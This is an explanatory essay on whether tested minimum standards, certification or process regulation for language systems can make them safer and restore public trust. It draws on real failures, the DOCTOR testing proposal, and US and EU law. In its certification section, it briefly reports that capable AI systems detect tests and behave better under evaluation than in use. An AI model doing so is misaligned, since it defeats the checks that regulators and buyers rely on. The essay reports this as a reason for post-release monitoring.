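# Minimum robustness and transparency standards for language systems, and whether they can restore public trust

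## What the terms mean and why standards are being asked for

Under the proposed minimum standards for language systems, nobody could sell or operate a covered product unless it had passed certain tests and its maker had disclosed certain facts. The law already treats household appliances somewhat like this. A language system is a complete, deployed product that takes in or produces human language, such as a translation service, an essay grader, a customer-service chatbot or an automated phone line.

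Supporters of such standards say they would make language systems safer. These systems can fail when people write or speak in ways the makers did not test, and a compulsory test might catch the failure before it does harm. Supporters also hope that a publicly known minimum standard would restore trust. The two claims need separate evidence, because people may not notice that a rule has made products safer, and a label can reassure them about a product that is no safer than before.

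### Failures in use

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook beside a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. Facebook's automatic translation turned his caption, roughly "good morning", into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest, and that a single letter separates the two phrases in colloquial Arabic. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police found their mistake while questioning the man and released him, and Facebook apologised, according to Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest*.

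The reason for the program's error is less clear. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log offered several guesses in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). One suggestion was that the greeting is used in everyday speech but seldom appears in the formal Arabic texts that translation programs learn from. Another reader found an obscure dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning", and guessed that the program had chosen it.

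In December 2025, an AI program that writes police reports from body-camera recordings produced one in which an officer in Heber City, Utah, turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing at the scene, and the program included dialogue from the film in its account of the incident, as police explained in Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Anyone reading that report would spot the error, but they might have missed it if the dialogue had come from a crime drama.

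The third case comes from the Canadian province of Ontario and concerns AI scribes, language systems that listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every company bidding to sell one the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals then read the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 systems the agency later approved had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine had made things up, including referrals and blood tests that nobody on the recording mentioned. Seventeen had missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

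The companies won approval anyway because of how the agency scored bids. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points out of 530, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. A bidder needed 371 points, with no minimum on any single criterion, so a company that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls could still have earned up to 407.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the findings concern 2024-era scribes, that better ones have since appeared, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will check the notes. The first point is fair, and the error counts do not measure the scribes on sale now. The last point is weaker, because guidelines told Ontario doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not make them confirm that they had. Better scribes also do not fix a scoring scheme in which accuracy hardly counted.

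The greeting and the frog are robustness failures because ordinary variation broke the system, in one case a colloquial phrase and in the other a television in the room. It is unclear whether the Ontario scribes had the same weakness, since two recordings are too few to show how performance changes with accent, noise or subject. Ontario does illustrate a transparency failure, in which outsiders had no way to know that a system would go wrong. The evaluators had recorded the errors, but a system could be on the approved list with any accuracy score, so a clinic could not tell from the list whether a system was likely to record the wrong drugs. The Auditor General also found that bidders had to describe how they controlled bias, for instance against patients with strong accents, but did not have to supply test results.

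The two kinds of failure can occur separately. A company might disclose that its dictation tool works poorly on Glaswegian speech, so buyers know about the weakness even though the tool is still fragile. Another company might publish nothing about a tool that works well.

Cases like these have led to calls for standards. Social Work Today reported that in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, a social worker described an AI summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any. Writing for the same institute, Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that transcription tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care, and that this will take robust regulation, testing and guidance. Such anecdotes show that failures happen and can be serious, but not how often they happen, which makes it hard to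 say how strict a standard should be.

### Systems, models and who answers for them

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is a component that companies can build into many different language systems. The proposal in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) covers any system that contains such a model but excludes raw language models, because it is unclear how to evaluate the performance of a model that has no set task. On this view, a translation app and a homework tutor built on the same model need separate sets of tests.

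Robustness, broadly, is how well a system keeps working when its inputs or conditions differ from those it was built and tested on. Tan and colleagues quote a narrower definition from the engineering body IEEE, about functioning correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". They dislike the implication that dialect is invalid input. A greeting in colloquial Arabic is valid, and researchers who class dialect as "noise" have already assumed whose language counts as normal. Tan and colleagues prefer the term reliability, which IEEE defines as the degree to which a system performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time.

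Under that definition, somebody has to write the conditions down, and whether a system counts as reliable depends on which conditions they choose. The 2017 error counts against a translation service's reliability if the conditions include everyday Palestinian speech, but if they cover only formal news text, the service could still count as reliable even though the error led to a man's arrest.

Tan and colleagues use the word "dimension" for each way in which real inputs vary, such as spelling, dialect or grammar. An average-case test estimates a system's overall performance when inputs vary along one dimension. A worst-case test searches the variants of an input for the one the system handles worst. The worst-case test is more relevant to a caption that is one letter away from a threat.

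Some failures are more basic. For months, callers who chose Spanish on the Washington State Department of Licensing's phone line heard an AI voice speaking English in a strong Spanish accent. The agency apologized and said it had fixed the fault (Fortune, 2026). Maya Edwards, who made the problem public, said in OPB's *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (2026) that she was surprised "that nobody checked it". One test call would have shown that the line did not perform its basic function under any conditions.

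European law separates two roles that bear on who should have made that decision. *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) quotes the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One organisation can be both. Under these definitions, Ontario's scribe companies would be providers and the clinics would be deployers.

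### From law to label

Regulations, standards and certificates are different but connected, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The car seat belt, an example Davenport uses, shows how they connect.

In 1960 the British Standards Institution, the national standards body, published BS 3254, a specification for seat belt assemblies. This was a technical standard, a document in which experts agree on what a product must do and how to test it. Davenport's example of a good requirement is that a belt clip shall not open under a force of so many newtons, followed by exact instructions for applying the force. Such a standard is not legally binding by itself. In 1966 the law began to require new cars to have front seat belts with an approval mark, but it did not require people in the front seats to wear them until 1983.

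Conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the requirements, comes between the standard and the mark. The maker may do it (first-party assessment), or an outside body may (third-party assessment). Certification is the written assurance that an independent body gives afterwards, often as a seal or label. Much of the Ontario process stopped short of certification. Companies attested that they met the security requirements, and 11 of the 20 approved companies supplied no outside audit report or certificate to support this.

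The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, notes that the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, whereas the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. According to the report, binding regulation usually sets the essential requirements, while voluntary standards, which are somewhat quicker to revise, set the specific requirements and test methods.

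The European Union formally links standards to law. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard and cites the result in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, relies on this mechanism.

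A minimum standard is one that every system in its scope must meet, while best practice is what a careful organisation does beyond that. Tan and colleagues expect regulators to focus on the minimum, and a company's own compliance team to set a stricter standard to protect the brand. Unlike a low mark within a total score, failure to meet a minimum can't be offset by points earned elsewhere. With a minimum standard for accuracy, points for having an Ontario office could not have made up for a scribe recording the wrong drug. Supply Ontario has since agreed to set minimum thresholds in future AI purchases, though it rejected the Auditor General's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

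Standards also differ in what they apply to. BS 3254 is a product standard. It applies to the belt and can have a pass mark, the score or measurement that the product must reach. A process standard applies to the organisation and sets how it must work (assess risks, test, keep records), but not what result its product must achieve. One of the certificates that Ontario's bidders could submit was for ISO 27001, the international process standard for managing information security. A scribe company could hold a valid ISO 27001 certificate while its scribe confused two drugs, because the certificate covers how the company protects data. Process standards are far easier to write for a technology whose good performance is hard to define, which partly explains their appeal to regulators.

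### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. A sensible policy presumably aims to match trust to trustworthiness, which sometimes means lowering trust.

The Israeli officers in 2017 trusted too much when they took an automatic translation as sufficient grounds for an arrest, though a colleague who read Arabic could have corrected it in seconds. A caller in Glasgow would trust too little if she hung up on an automated council line that would have understood her. Many people might do the same. The University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* cites a survey in which 71 per cent of people in Scotland were concerned that AI may struggle to understand them, compared with 52 per cent across the UK. The concern has some basis, because speech recognition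 makes more errors with some regional accents. But a caller who avoids a system that copes well with her accent loses a service and gains no protection.

The National Academies committee is wary of making trust a goal. Its report "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" safety-critical systems that contain machine learning, and the committee takes building public trust to mean keeping people informed of risks and benefits. It also notes that when new products arrive quickly, trust in their performance can be "presumed until there are demonstrated failures". It would prefer that manufacturers show a system is safe enough before it is widely used.

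Talk of restoring public trust in language systems assumes that the public once trusted them and then stopped. That may have happened, but people may also have used these systems because they were free, or because a phone line offered nothing else, without ever trusting them much. A single survey cannot settle the matter, because showing a decline requires repeated measurements of the same population. If the public never had much trust in these systems, a standard would have to create it, which may be a different task from repairing trust after a scandal.

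There are four positions on what to do. Some people want regulators to set tested minimum standards, with pass marks for handling the kinds of variation a system will meet in use. Others would regulate process and documentation instead, requiring providers to assess risks, run tests and publish what they find, without having to reach a fixed score. A third group would wait, or keep standards voluntary, because they fear fixing rules to a technology that will soon have changed. A fourth group thinks that public trust depends mainly on institutions, such as regulators and courts that people believe will act when something goes wrong, and that test scores will do little for it. These groups disagree largely about facts: whether anyone can measure robustness well enough to justify a pass mark, what disclosure does for the people who receive it, whether standards and certificates change public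 trust, and what safety standards achieved in industries that adopted them earlier.

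## The case for tested minimum standards

The idea of a tested minimum for language systems goes back to 2021, when Tan and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce and two universities in Singapore, compared such systems with household appliances. People expect appliances not to give them electric shocks, and an international standard, IEC 60335-1, sets minimum safety requirements for them. The researchers argued that people should also be able to expect a minimum level of safety and fairness from language systems. They proposed a kind of test that would produce a score for which regulators could set a pass mark.

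Minimum standards need numbers because a rule without them is easy to satisfy. The European Commission was then planning to make developers of high-risk systems report their "capabilities and limitations", and a bill in Washington State required public agencies to report a system's potential effects on civil rights. There are many ways to measure bias, and Tan and colleagues observe that companies use the definition they find most reasonable, or perhaps easiest to implement. If a regulator instead names the dimension, the metric and the lowest acceptable score, a company has to reach that score and cannot substitute a thoughtful description of the risks.

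### Why ordinary test scores look too good

Developers usually train a language system on most of a large set of examples and measure its accuracy on the rest, called held-out data. Because the training and test examples come from the same source, the score is a good guide only to the system's accuracy on similar examples. If speakers of colloquial Singapore English wrote 2 per cent of the examples, a system could get every one of theirs wrong and still score 98 per cent.

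By 2021, some researchers had reported that language systems matched people at translation and question answering, while others had shown that misspellings or text from an unfamiliar source could make similar systems fail. The studies that Tan and colleagues cite for these failures are too old to show how often current systems fail this way, but they establish that a system can score highly on held-out test data and still fail on ordinary input.

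One remedy is to write harder test questions by hand. CheckList, a 2020 toolkit for doing this, borrowed the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering and won the best paper award at a leading conference in the field. Tan and colleagues call it invaluable as a first step, but they think it may still make systems look more reliable than they are. People who write test questions have to guess what will confuse a model, and nobody can do that accurately for models as large and complex as those now in use. Even hard questions are unlikely to be the ones a particular model handles worst, so its score will be higher than its true worst-case performance.

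Different models also fail on different inputs, so a hand-made worst-case test would need new questions for every system, which would be expensive. One research team spent $60,000 to collect 96,000 question-and-answer pairs for a single dataset.

Hand-made test sets also tend to mix several kinds of variation. Questions collected from a new website may differ from the training data in subject, spelling and formality at once, so the developer cannot tell which difference caused a low score. Developers could build a separate set for each kind of variation, but the number of sets would grow quickly, and developers would have to repeat the work as the language changed.

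A computer can search for failures much more efficiently. In an adversarial attack, a program alters an input in many ways to find a version that the model gets wrong. Many attacks use any change that produces an error. They may alter several things at once until no real person would write the result, and early attacks often changed the input's meaning, so that the answer counted as wrong was in fact right. Tan and colleagues keep the search but limit it to variants that people might plausibly produce, along one dimension at a time, such as spelling. A failure then shows which kind of variation the system cannot handle.

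### How the test works

The general test has the same steps whatever the system does:

1. Choose a dimension, such as grammatical variation, and a way of generating variants along it, such as a program that changes verb endings.
2. Take one input from a source dataset, for instance an essay that a teacher marked B, and decide what output the system ought to give for its variants. If the variation should make no difference, the right output is still B.
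3. Sample a set of variants of that input.
4. Run the system on every variant and score each output against the right one.
5. For an average-case test, keep the mean of those scores. For a worst-case test, keep the lowest score and the variant that produced it.
6. Do the same for every input in the dataset, and average the results.

In symbols, let X be the set of inputs, C(x) the sampled variants of an input x, and S(c) the system's score on a variant c. Then:

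average-case score = (1/|X|) × Σ over x in X of [mean of S(c) for c in C(x)]

worst-case score = (1/|X|) × Σ over x in X of [minimum of S(c) for c in C(x)]

The worst-case score is therefore also an average. It estimates how the system would do if every user wrote in the form it handles worst. This differs from the system's score on the single most damaging sentence anyone can find, which would be zero for almost any system.

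Tan and colleagues describe this figure as a valid lower bound for the dimension, meaning that performance on that kind of variation should not fall below it. But the bound holds only for the variants the program has tried, and a larger sample may include a worse one. Two laboratories could therefore report different worst cases for the same system, so a standard would have to set the sample size as well as the pass mark.

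The average-case test has a different weakness. Its result may be biased without data on how often each variant occurs in real use. A worst-case test requires only knowing that a variant is possible, which is an advantage when the people at risk speak a dialect that few datasets contain.

### From concerns to pass marks

The test is part of a longer procedure called DOCTOR, after the initials of its six steps: define the requirements, operationalise the dimensions, construct the tests, test the system and report, observe the system in use, and refine the requirements.

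Most of the difficult choices come in the first step, when people decide which dimensions to test, which metric to use and what score is good enough. Tan and colleagues divide this work among several groups. Linguists advise on general features of language, such as alternative spellings or the mixing of two languages in a sentence. Specialists in the task know its pitfalls, such as an essay grader rewarding length. Ethicists and social scientists deal with sensitive attributes such as gender, ethnicity and disability. Representatives of the people the system will affect help decide which dimensions to prioritize, since nobody can test them all.

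Ethicists then set the pass marks in consultation with everyone else. In doing so, they ask what happens to the most underrepresented members of a community if the system works less well for them. They may conclude that nobody should build the system.

The second step is to turn each concern into something a program can vary. "Gender" is too vague to test, but a program can test "gender pronouns" by swapping "he" for "she" and comparing the outputs. Engineers then write the tests, preferably as black-box tests, which examine only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Companies often refuse to show anyone their code, so black-box tests make outside audits easier. They also let people outside the development team write the tests.

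In the fourth step, testers run the system and report its scores on each dimension, perhaps on its model card, a short public document describing a model. They can keep the altered inputs so that an auditor can check later whether the test worked as intended. In the last two steps, which take place after launch, users report problems through a panel of affected people or just an online form, and the testers add dimensions or change the pass marks in response. A certificate would presumably need renewing, because its requirements keep changing.

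Three groups would each run their own version of the tests. A development team would test throughout development to find weaknesses. Specialists within the company but separate from the developers would test all its language systems against a company-wide standard before major releases and after incidents, and perhaps also test products picked at random. A regulator would test systems at certification and in outside audits, using more general and less comprehensive tests than the company's own.

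The regulator would keep its test sentences hidden from developers so that it and the public had reason to believe the results. A developer who had the sentences could train the system on them, and a high score would then show only that the system had learned those sentences. The regulator could still publish the requirements, including the dimension, metric and pass mark, much as students know the syllabus for an exam but not the questions.

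### Grading essays in Singapore

Tan and colleagues illustrate the first step with an imaginary case in which Singapore's education ministry sets reliability requirements for every program that grades students' writing. Studies they cite found that automated scoring gave some groups, including African American men, lower marks than human graders did on an essay task in the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate study.

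The problem is harder in Singapore because people there use a prestige variety of English, a colloquial one, and Chinese, Malay, Tamil and many other languages. Many students do not speak English at home, but schools teach every subject in English except the other languages, and fluency in the prestige variety is associated with higher social and economic status. A grader that marks down colloquial grammar in a history essay would therefore tend to mark down poorer students for something the exam is not testing. A grader that reacts strongly to misspellings would penalise students with dyslexia. A lower mark could keep a student out of their chosen university course.

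How a score should respond to changes in an answer depends on what the exam is for. Some exams test content, such as knowledge of history, and others test language skills, such as grammar. The table shows the right response for each kind of score.

| Change in the answer | Content score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No change | No change |
| Simpler vocabulary | No change | No change |
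| Misspelling of words other than key terms | No change | No change |
| Grammatical variation | No change | Change, if it is an error in the variety of English the student is expected to use |
| Signs of a student's ethnicity, gender or other sensitive attribute | No change | No change |

All the "no change" entries for content assume that the answer remains correct. The grader should still distinguish a proper answer from one that a student has written to trick it. Sentence structure carried over from a student's first language should never affect a content score. Whether it counts as an error in a grammar exam depends on which English the ministry expects, which is a question of language policy that testing cannot settle.

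Tan and colleagues do not give figures for this case, so these numbers are invented. The ministry takes 100 history essays that teachers have already marked, and a program produces five versions of each with different grammar and the same content. The grader's mark matches the teacher's on 450 of the 500 texts, so its average-case score is 90 per cent. In the worst-case test, an essay counts as correct only if the marks match on all five versions. This happens for 72 of the 100 essays, so the worst-case score is 72 per cent.

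They recommend expressing the pass mark as a relative difference between the two scores:

(90 − 72) / 90 = 0.20, or 20 per cent

If the ministry permits a drop of 10 per cent, the grader fails. To pass with the same average, it would have needed a worst-case score of at least 81 per cent.

The grader made 50 mistakes, spread over 28 essays. If it had instead made them on all five versions of just ten essays, its average would still have been 90 per cent, but its worst-case score would also have been 90 per cent and the drop would have been zero. The relative drop measures how much the result depends on grammar, but not how accurate the grader is. A poor grader with an average of 60 per cent and a worst case of 55 would pass, because its drop is only about 8 per cent. The ministry would therefore need to set a minimum for the scores as well as a limit on the relative drop.

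A different product would also need a different list of dimensions. Tan and colleagues give a second imaginary example, a system that detects violent posts on American social media. Spelling, dialect and idiom should not affect its output, much as with the history essays. But some communities have reclaimed slurs that others use against them, and the system should flag such a word only when an outsider uses it. It therefore needs signs of who is writing, which must not affect an essay grader's output. A minimum standard for "language systems" in general would in practice be a set of standards, one for each kind of use.

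### From passing a test to public trust

Tan and colleagues expect such standards to increase public trust in several steps. Once there are quantitative tests, regulators can write enforceable standards and certifiers can check products against them. Companies that buy language systems will insist on certified ones to protect themselves from lawsuits and brand damage. Makers then have a commercial reason to build better systems, which do less harm, and the public comes to trust the technology more.

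Researchers have demonstrated only the first part of this case. Earlier studies showed that systems with high accuracy can fail on ordinary variation in language, and that a program can find such failures along a single dimension, such as word endings. Tan and colleagues argue for the rest but did not test any real system with DOCTOR, and they acknowledge that no suitable standards or certificates existed when they wrote.

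Their evidence about buyers is thin. They cite the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, which reported that customers increasingly give ethical concerns as a reason for not hiring AI suppliers. But buyers' stated concerns can differ from what they pay for. Ontario's purchasing agency had good reason to avoid a scandal, yet it gave accuracy very little weight.

It is more plausible that minimum standards would reduce harm, because a system kept off the market can't misgrade anyone. The size of the reduction depends on whether the tests cover the failures that hurt people. Tests of spelling, dialect and grammar might have caught the weakness behind the 2017 mistranslation, but they would not have caught the program that wrote that a Utah police officer had turned into a frog, because that error came from a film playing in the room.

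The claim that reducing harm will increase trust has the least support. Tan and colleagues reason that people trust tools when they are assured that nobody will come to harm even in the worst case, and that mature industries provide this assurance through reliability standards. But a standard can only reassure people who have heard of it and believe the organisation behind it. Experiments on labels and certificates could test whether people would be reassured, but the 2021 proposal is not based on any.

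The researchers themselves raise three difficulties. The first is that the test sentences are synthetic and may not reflect real language. For example, if a program rewrites standard English as African American English, it may be impossible to guarantee that speakers of that dialect would use all the sentences it produces. A system could then fail on text that nobody writes, or pass and still serve real speakers badly. Tan and colleagues suggest that future programs might offer such guarantees, or that people could check the output.

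They also recognise that the choice of dimensions is a question of "values and power". Linguists can list the ways in which Singaporeans' English varies, but their expertise cannot settle whether dyslexic students or Tamil speakers should come first when the ministry can afford only one more test. They propose a code of ethics and discussions that include everyone affected. This leaves open who decides when the students' representatives want a permitted drop of 5 per cent and the ministry wants 15. The choice of that person may matter more than the method of testing.

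Heavy regulation of every application could slow innovation, so Tan and colleagues want the burden to match the potential for harm. They intend the appliance-style minimum for products that are neither sensitive nor safety-critical and that belong to otherwise unregulated industries. Low-risk products could be tested on fewer dimensions, with less consultation, while medical systems, among others, would face stricter requirements. This answers much of the objection about innovation, but someone must first classify the risks, and companies will have an interest in the result.

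### The 2026 argument for certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) develops the part of the argument about buyers, and applies it to AI in general. It starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one, so honest sellers lose out. On this account, a company that spends heavily on making its AI safe has the same problem, because careless competitors can market their products in the same words.

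Voluntary disclosure does not solve this problem. A company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to lawyers who may sue it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids both risks. Investors are no better than customers at judging how safe a system is. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but the result fits the claim that people can value safety without being able to recognise it.

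The proposed solution has three layers: regulation, technical standards and independent certification. In the Singapore case, a law might require graders to treat students fairly whichever variety of English they speak. A standard would specify grammatical variation as a dimension and 10 per cent as the permitted drop, and a certifier with no stake in the product would run the hidden test.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, however, do not think a minimum standard is enough, because companies have little reason to improve a product once it has passed and may stop there. They compared ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits anyone. An essay grader could pass every robustness test without helping students write better. They therefore want certificates with several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible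 organisations already collect, and the higher ones would require proof of good results in use.

They also set five requirements for a certification scheme. Its results must be comparable across products, it must evaluate deployed systems as well as models, and it must measure benefits alongside risks. The certifiers must be independent of the AI industry, and buyers must be able to understand and act on the results.

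Their evidence that certification changes a market comes from other fields. SOC 2 is a voluntary standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data. No law required it; it spread because large business customers began to demand it, as Tan and colleagues predicted buyers would. But those customers were protecting their own data. A school that buys an essay grader does not suffer when the software misgrades a student, so the school has less reason to pay for a certified one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many buyers still choose on price, convenience, speed or brand, and that certification will matter only if purchasing rules, insurers and regulators take it into account.

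They also warn that pass marks are less reliable because the most capable AI systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A regulator can hide the test sentences from developers but not from the system, so even a perfectly secret test will produce too high a score if the system behaves better in the test than in use. They conclude that testing before release needs to be combined with monitoring afterwards, which the last two steps of DOCTOR also provide for.

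### Connecticut's pilot

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite Connecticut's HB 5222, which the governor signed in June 2026, as early evidence that lawmakers see the need for independent checks. They describe it as a pilot in which independent verification organisations assess whether AI systems meet objectives the state has defined. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach, also says the state sets safety goals based on outcomes.

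The law leaves much more to the verifiers than these accounts suggest. The pilot is in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026). The section names the harms to prevent only broadly, as personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms "and other harms". An organisation applying to be a verifier must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, as well as the metrics, target levels and method of measurement. The state's Department of Consumer Protection then approves up to five organisations.

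Every verifier in Connecticut must name target levels, so the state will have pass marks of a kind, but there may be five different sets of them. This could be a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which tests work best. It also lets companies choose the most lenient verifier, and it makes results hard to compare, although comparability was the first thing Papakonstantinou and colleagues asked of a scheme. The main safeguard is that the department can withdraw a verifier's approval, for instance if a serious flaw in the verifier's methods leads to a verified model causing a harm that the verifier was supposed to guard against.

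Under the final version of the bill, the verifiers check whether AI models adhere to standards that reflect best practices, rather than a legal minimum. An earlier version would have had them check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the legislature's research office, OLR (2026). Section 47 does not require companies to seek verification.

The verifiers will also assess models, whereas the 2021 proposal covered only complete systems. The Connecticut law partly compensates for this difference by requiring verifiers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change in its intended use or operating setting.

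A verified company gets a limited advantage in court. When someone sues it over an injury or property damage, it can present its verification as evidence if the case concerns a risk the verification covered. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It can never use the verification as evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

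The section takes effect on 1 October 2027 and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the start, when the verifiers may have had little chance to verify anything. The law's suggested topics for the evaluation include whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm, how many companies took part and how it affected innovation, but not public trust. Fathom maintains that verification will give consumers and businesses confidence in AI products, but the state has not committed to testing that claim.

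It is also uncertain whether the verifiers can supply sound target levels. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside assessment has advantages, including fewer conflicts of interest, but warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

California followed in September 2026 with an even more cautious law. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for designating verification organisations. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also announce prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. As in Connecticut, no company has to undergo an audit to operate, so the maker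 of a system that would fail can decline to have it tested.

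## The case for regulating process and documentation

Supporters of process regulation agree with Tan and colleagues that companies should have to test their language systems. But they think each company should choose the test and the passing score for its own product, write down its reasons, and give the results to buyers and inspectors. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach to the systems it classes as high-risk.

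One reason is that "accuracy" means little until someone names a task. Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups writing Europe's AI standards, gives the example of a cancer that 1 per cent of people have. Test A always reports "no cancer". Test B catches every case but also raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of healthy people. Test A is wrong about 1 per cent of people and test B about 1.98 per cent, so the useless test is more accurate. The European Commission tried to avoid this problem in its instructions to the standards bodies, which define accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for and treat statistical accuracy as only one possible measure.

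No single limit on false alarms could be right for all language systems. A program that screens emergency calls for signs of a heart attack should be allowed many false alarms, but a program that checks essays for cheating should be allowed very few, because each one is an accusation against a student.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, applied similar reasoning to the AI Act in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that standards may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, or a single robustness measure for all of them, and should instead require providers to show that their chosen measures and thresholds are appropriate. The JRC still wants requirements precise enough to check, and notes that a document containing only guidance cannot give a company a presumption of conformity.

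Fixed numbers also go out of date. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. Any score lawmakers had written into it would have suited the translation systems and text classifiers of that time, and changing it would have required amending the law. But this is mainly an argument against putting numbers in a statute, since technical standards are easier to revise. The British seat-belt specification had new editions in 1988 and 1991, and a UN regulation replaced it in 2002, while the duty to wear a belt remained in force.

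### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently throughout their life. It gives no figure for "appropriate". The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including ones that arise when people use them, which presumably covers a student's misspelling.

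Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. The instructions for use must give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with the metrics for accuracy. They must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. If the Singapore essay grader were on sale in Europe, its maker would have to publish its tested accuracy in the instructions. If the maker knew that marks became less reliable when students used colloquial grammar, it would have to include that too. The instructions go to the school, and Article 13 does not require anyone to show them to students. (Article 50 separately deals with what people learn when they are talking to a chatbot.)

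Whether a language system is high-risk depends on its use, and one of the two routes into the category is a list of uses in an annex to the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields on the list. Another firm, Lewis Silkin, cautions in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the list covers only certain uses within such fields. It includes programs that grade students, because they evaluate learning outcomes, and programs that filter job applications. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a listed use, and its preamble gives the example of translating initial documents.

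The other route is through product safety law, under which a language system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine or another regulated product. A 2026 amendment narrowed this route to components whose purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A voice assistant meant to stop a factory machine when somebody shouts might qualify, but one that only helps a worker look up the machine's manual would not.

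Many ordinary language systems therefore fall outside these rules. Facebook's translation tool, which contributed to an arrest in 2017, would probably not count as high-risk because Facebook offered it to people reading posts, not to the police. Nor would a general customer-service chatbot. The Act concentrates on uses where errors are likely to be serious, whereas Tan and colleagues wanted minimum standards for low-risk products as well.

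### What a harmonised standard adds

Articles 13 and 15 do not specify how many tests a provider should run or how to write up the results. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide these details. The European Commission has asked for them in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, transparency, accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them through a joint committee, JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the text. The Commission then checks that each finished standard reflects the law accurately before citing it.

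After that citation, an authority that doubts a product has to prove that it does not conform, which is a considerable advantage for the provider. But a company that follows a harmonised standard on logging gets no presumption that its system is accurate.

These standards are voluntary. Providers can use other standards or their own technical solutions, as long as they document their choice and supply evidence that it meets the law. One example in the drafts is a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own approach from a detailed risk assessment. This flexibility is part of the appeal of process regulation, since a small company with an unusual product doesn't have to wait for a committee to write a test for it.

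### Quality management under EN 18286

EN 18286 was the first of these standards to be published. It covers the quality management system, which is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to ensure its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard especially to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have one.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), in the version released for comment, shows how this kind of regulation works in practice. The provider must first turn the law into complete, unambiguous and verifiable requirements for each AI system, including its accuracy and robustness. The provider then writes a test plan suited to the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The plan must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results,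 and must describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce them. The provider must keep written evidence of the results and finish validating the system before putting it on the market.

The draft provides for pass marks, but each provider sets its own. The hypothetical Singapore grader failed because its score fell by 20 per cent and the ministry allowed only 10. Under the draft, the grader's maker could set the limit at 25 per cent in its test plan, and the same results would pass. The maker would have to keep a record of the limit, and an inspector could question it.

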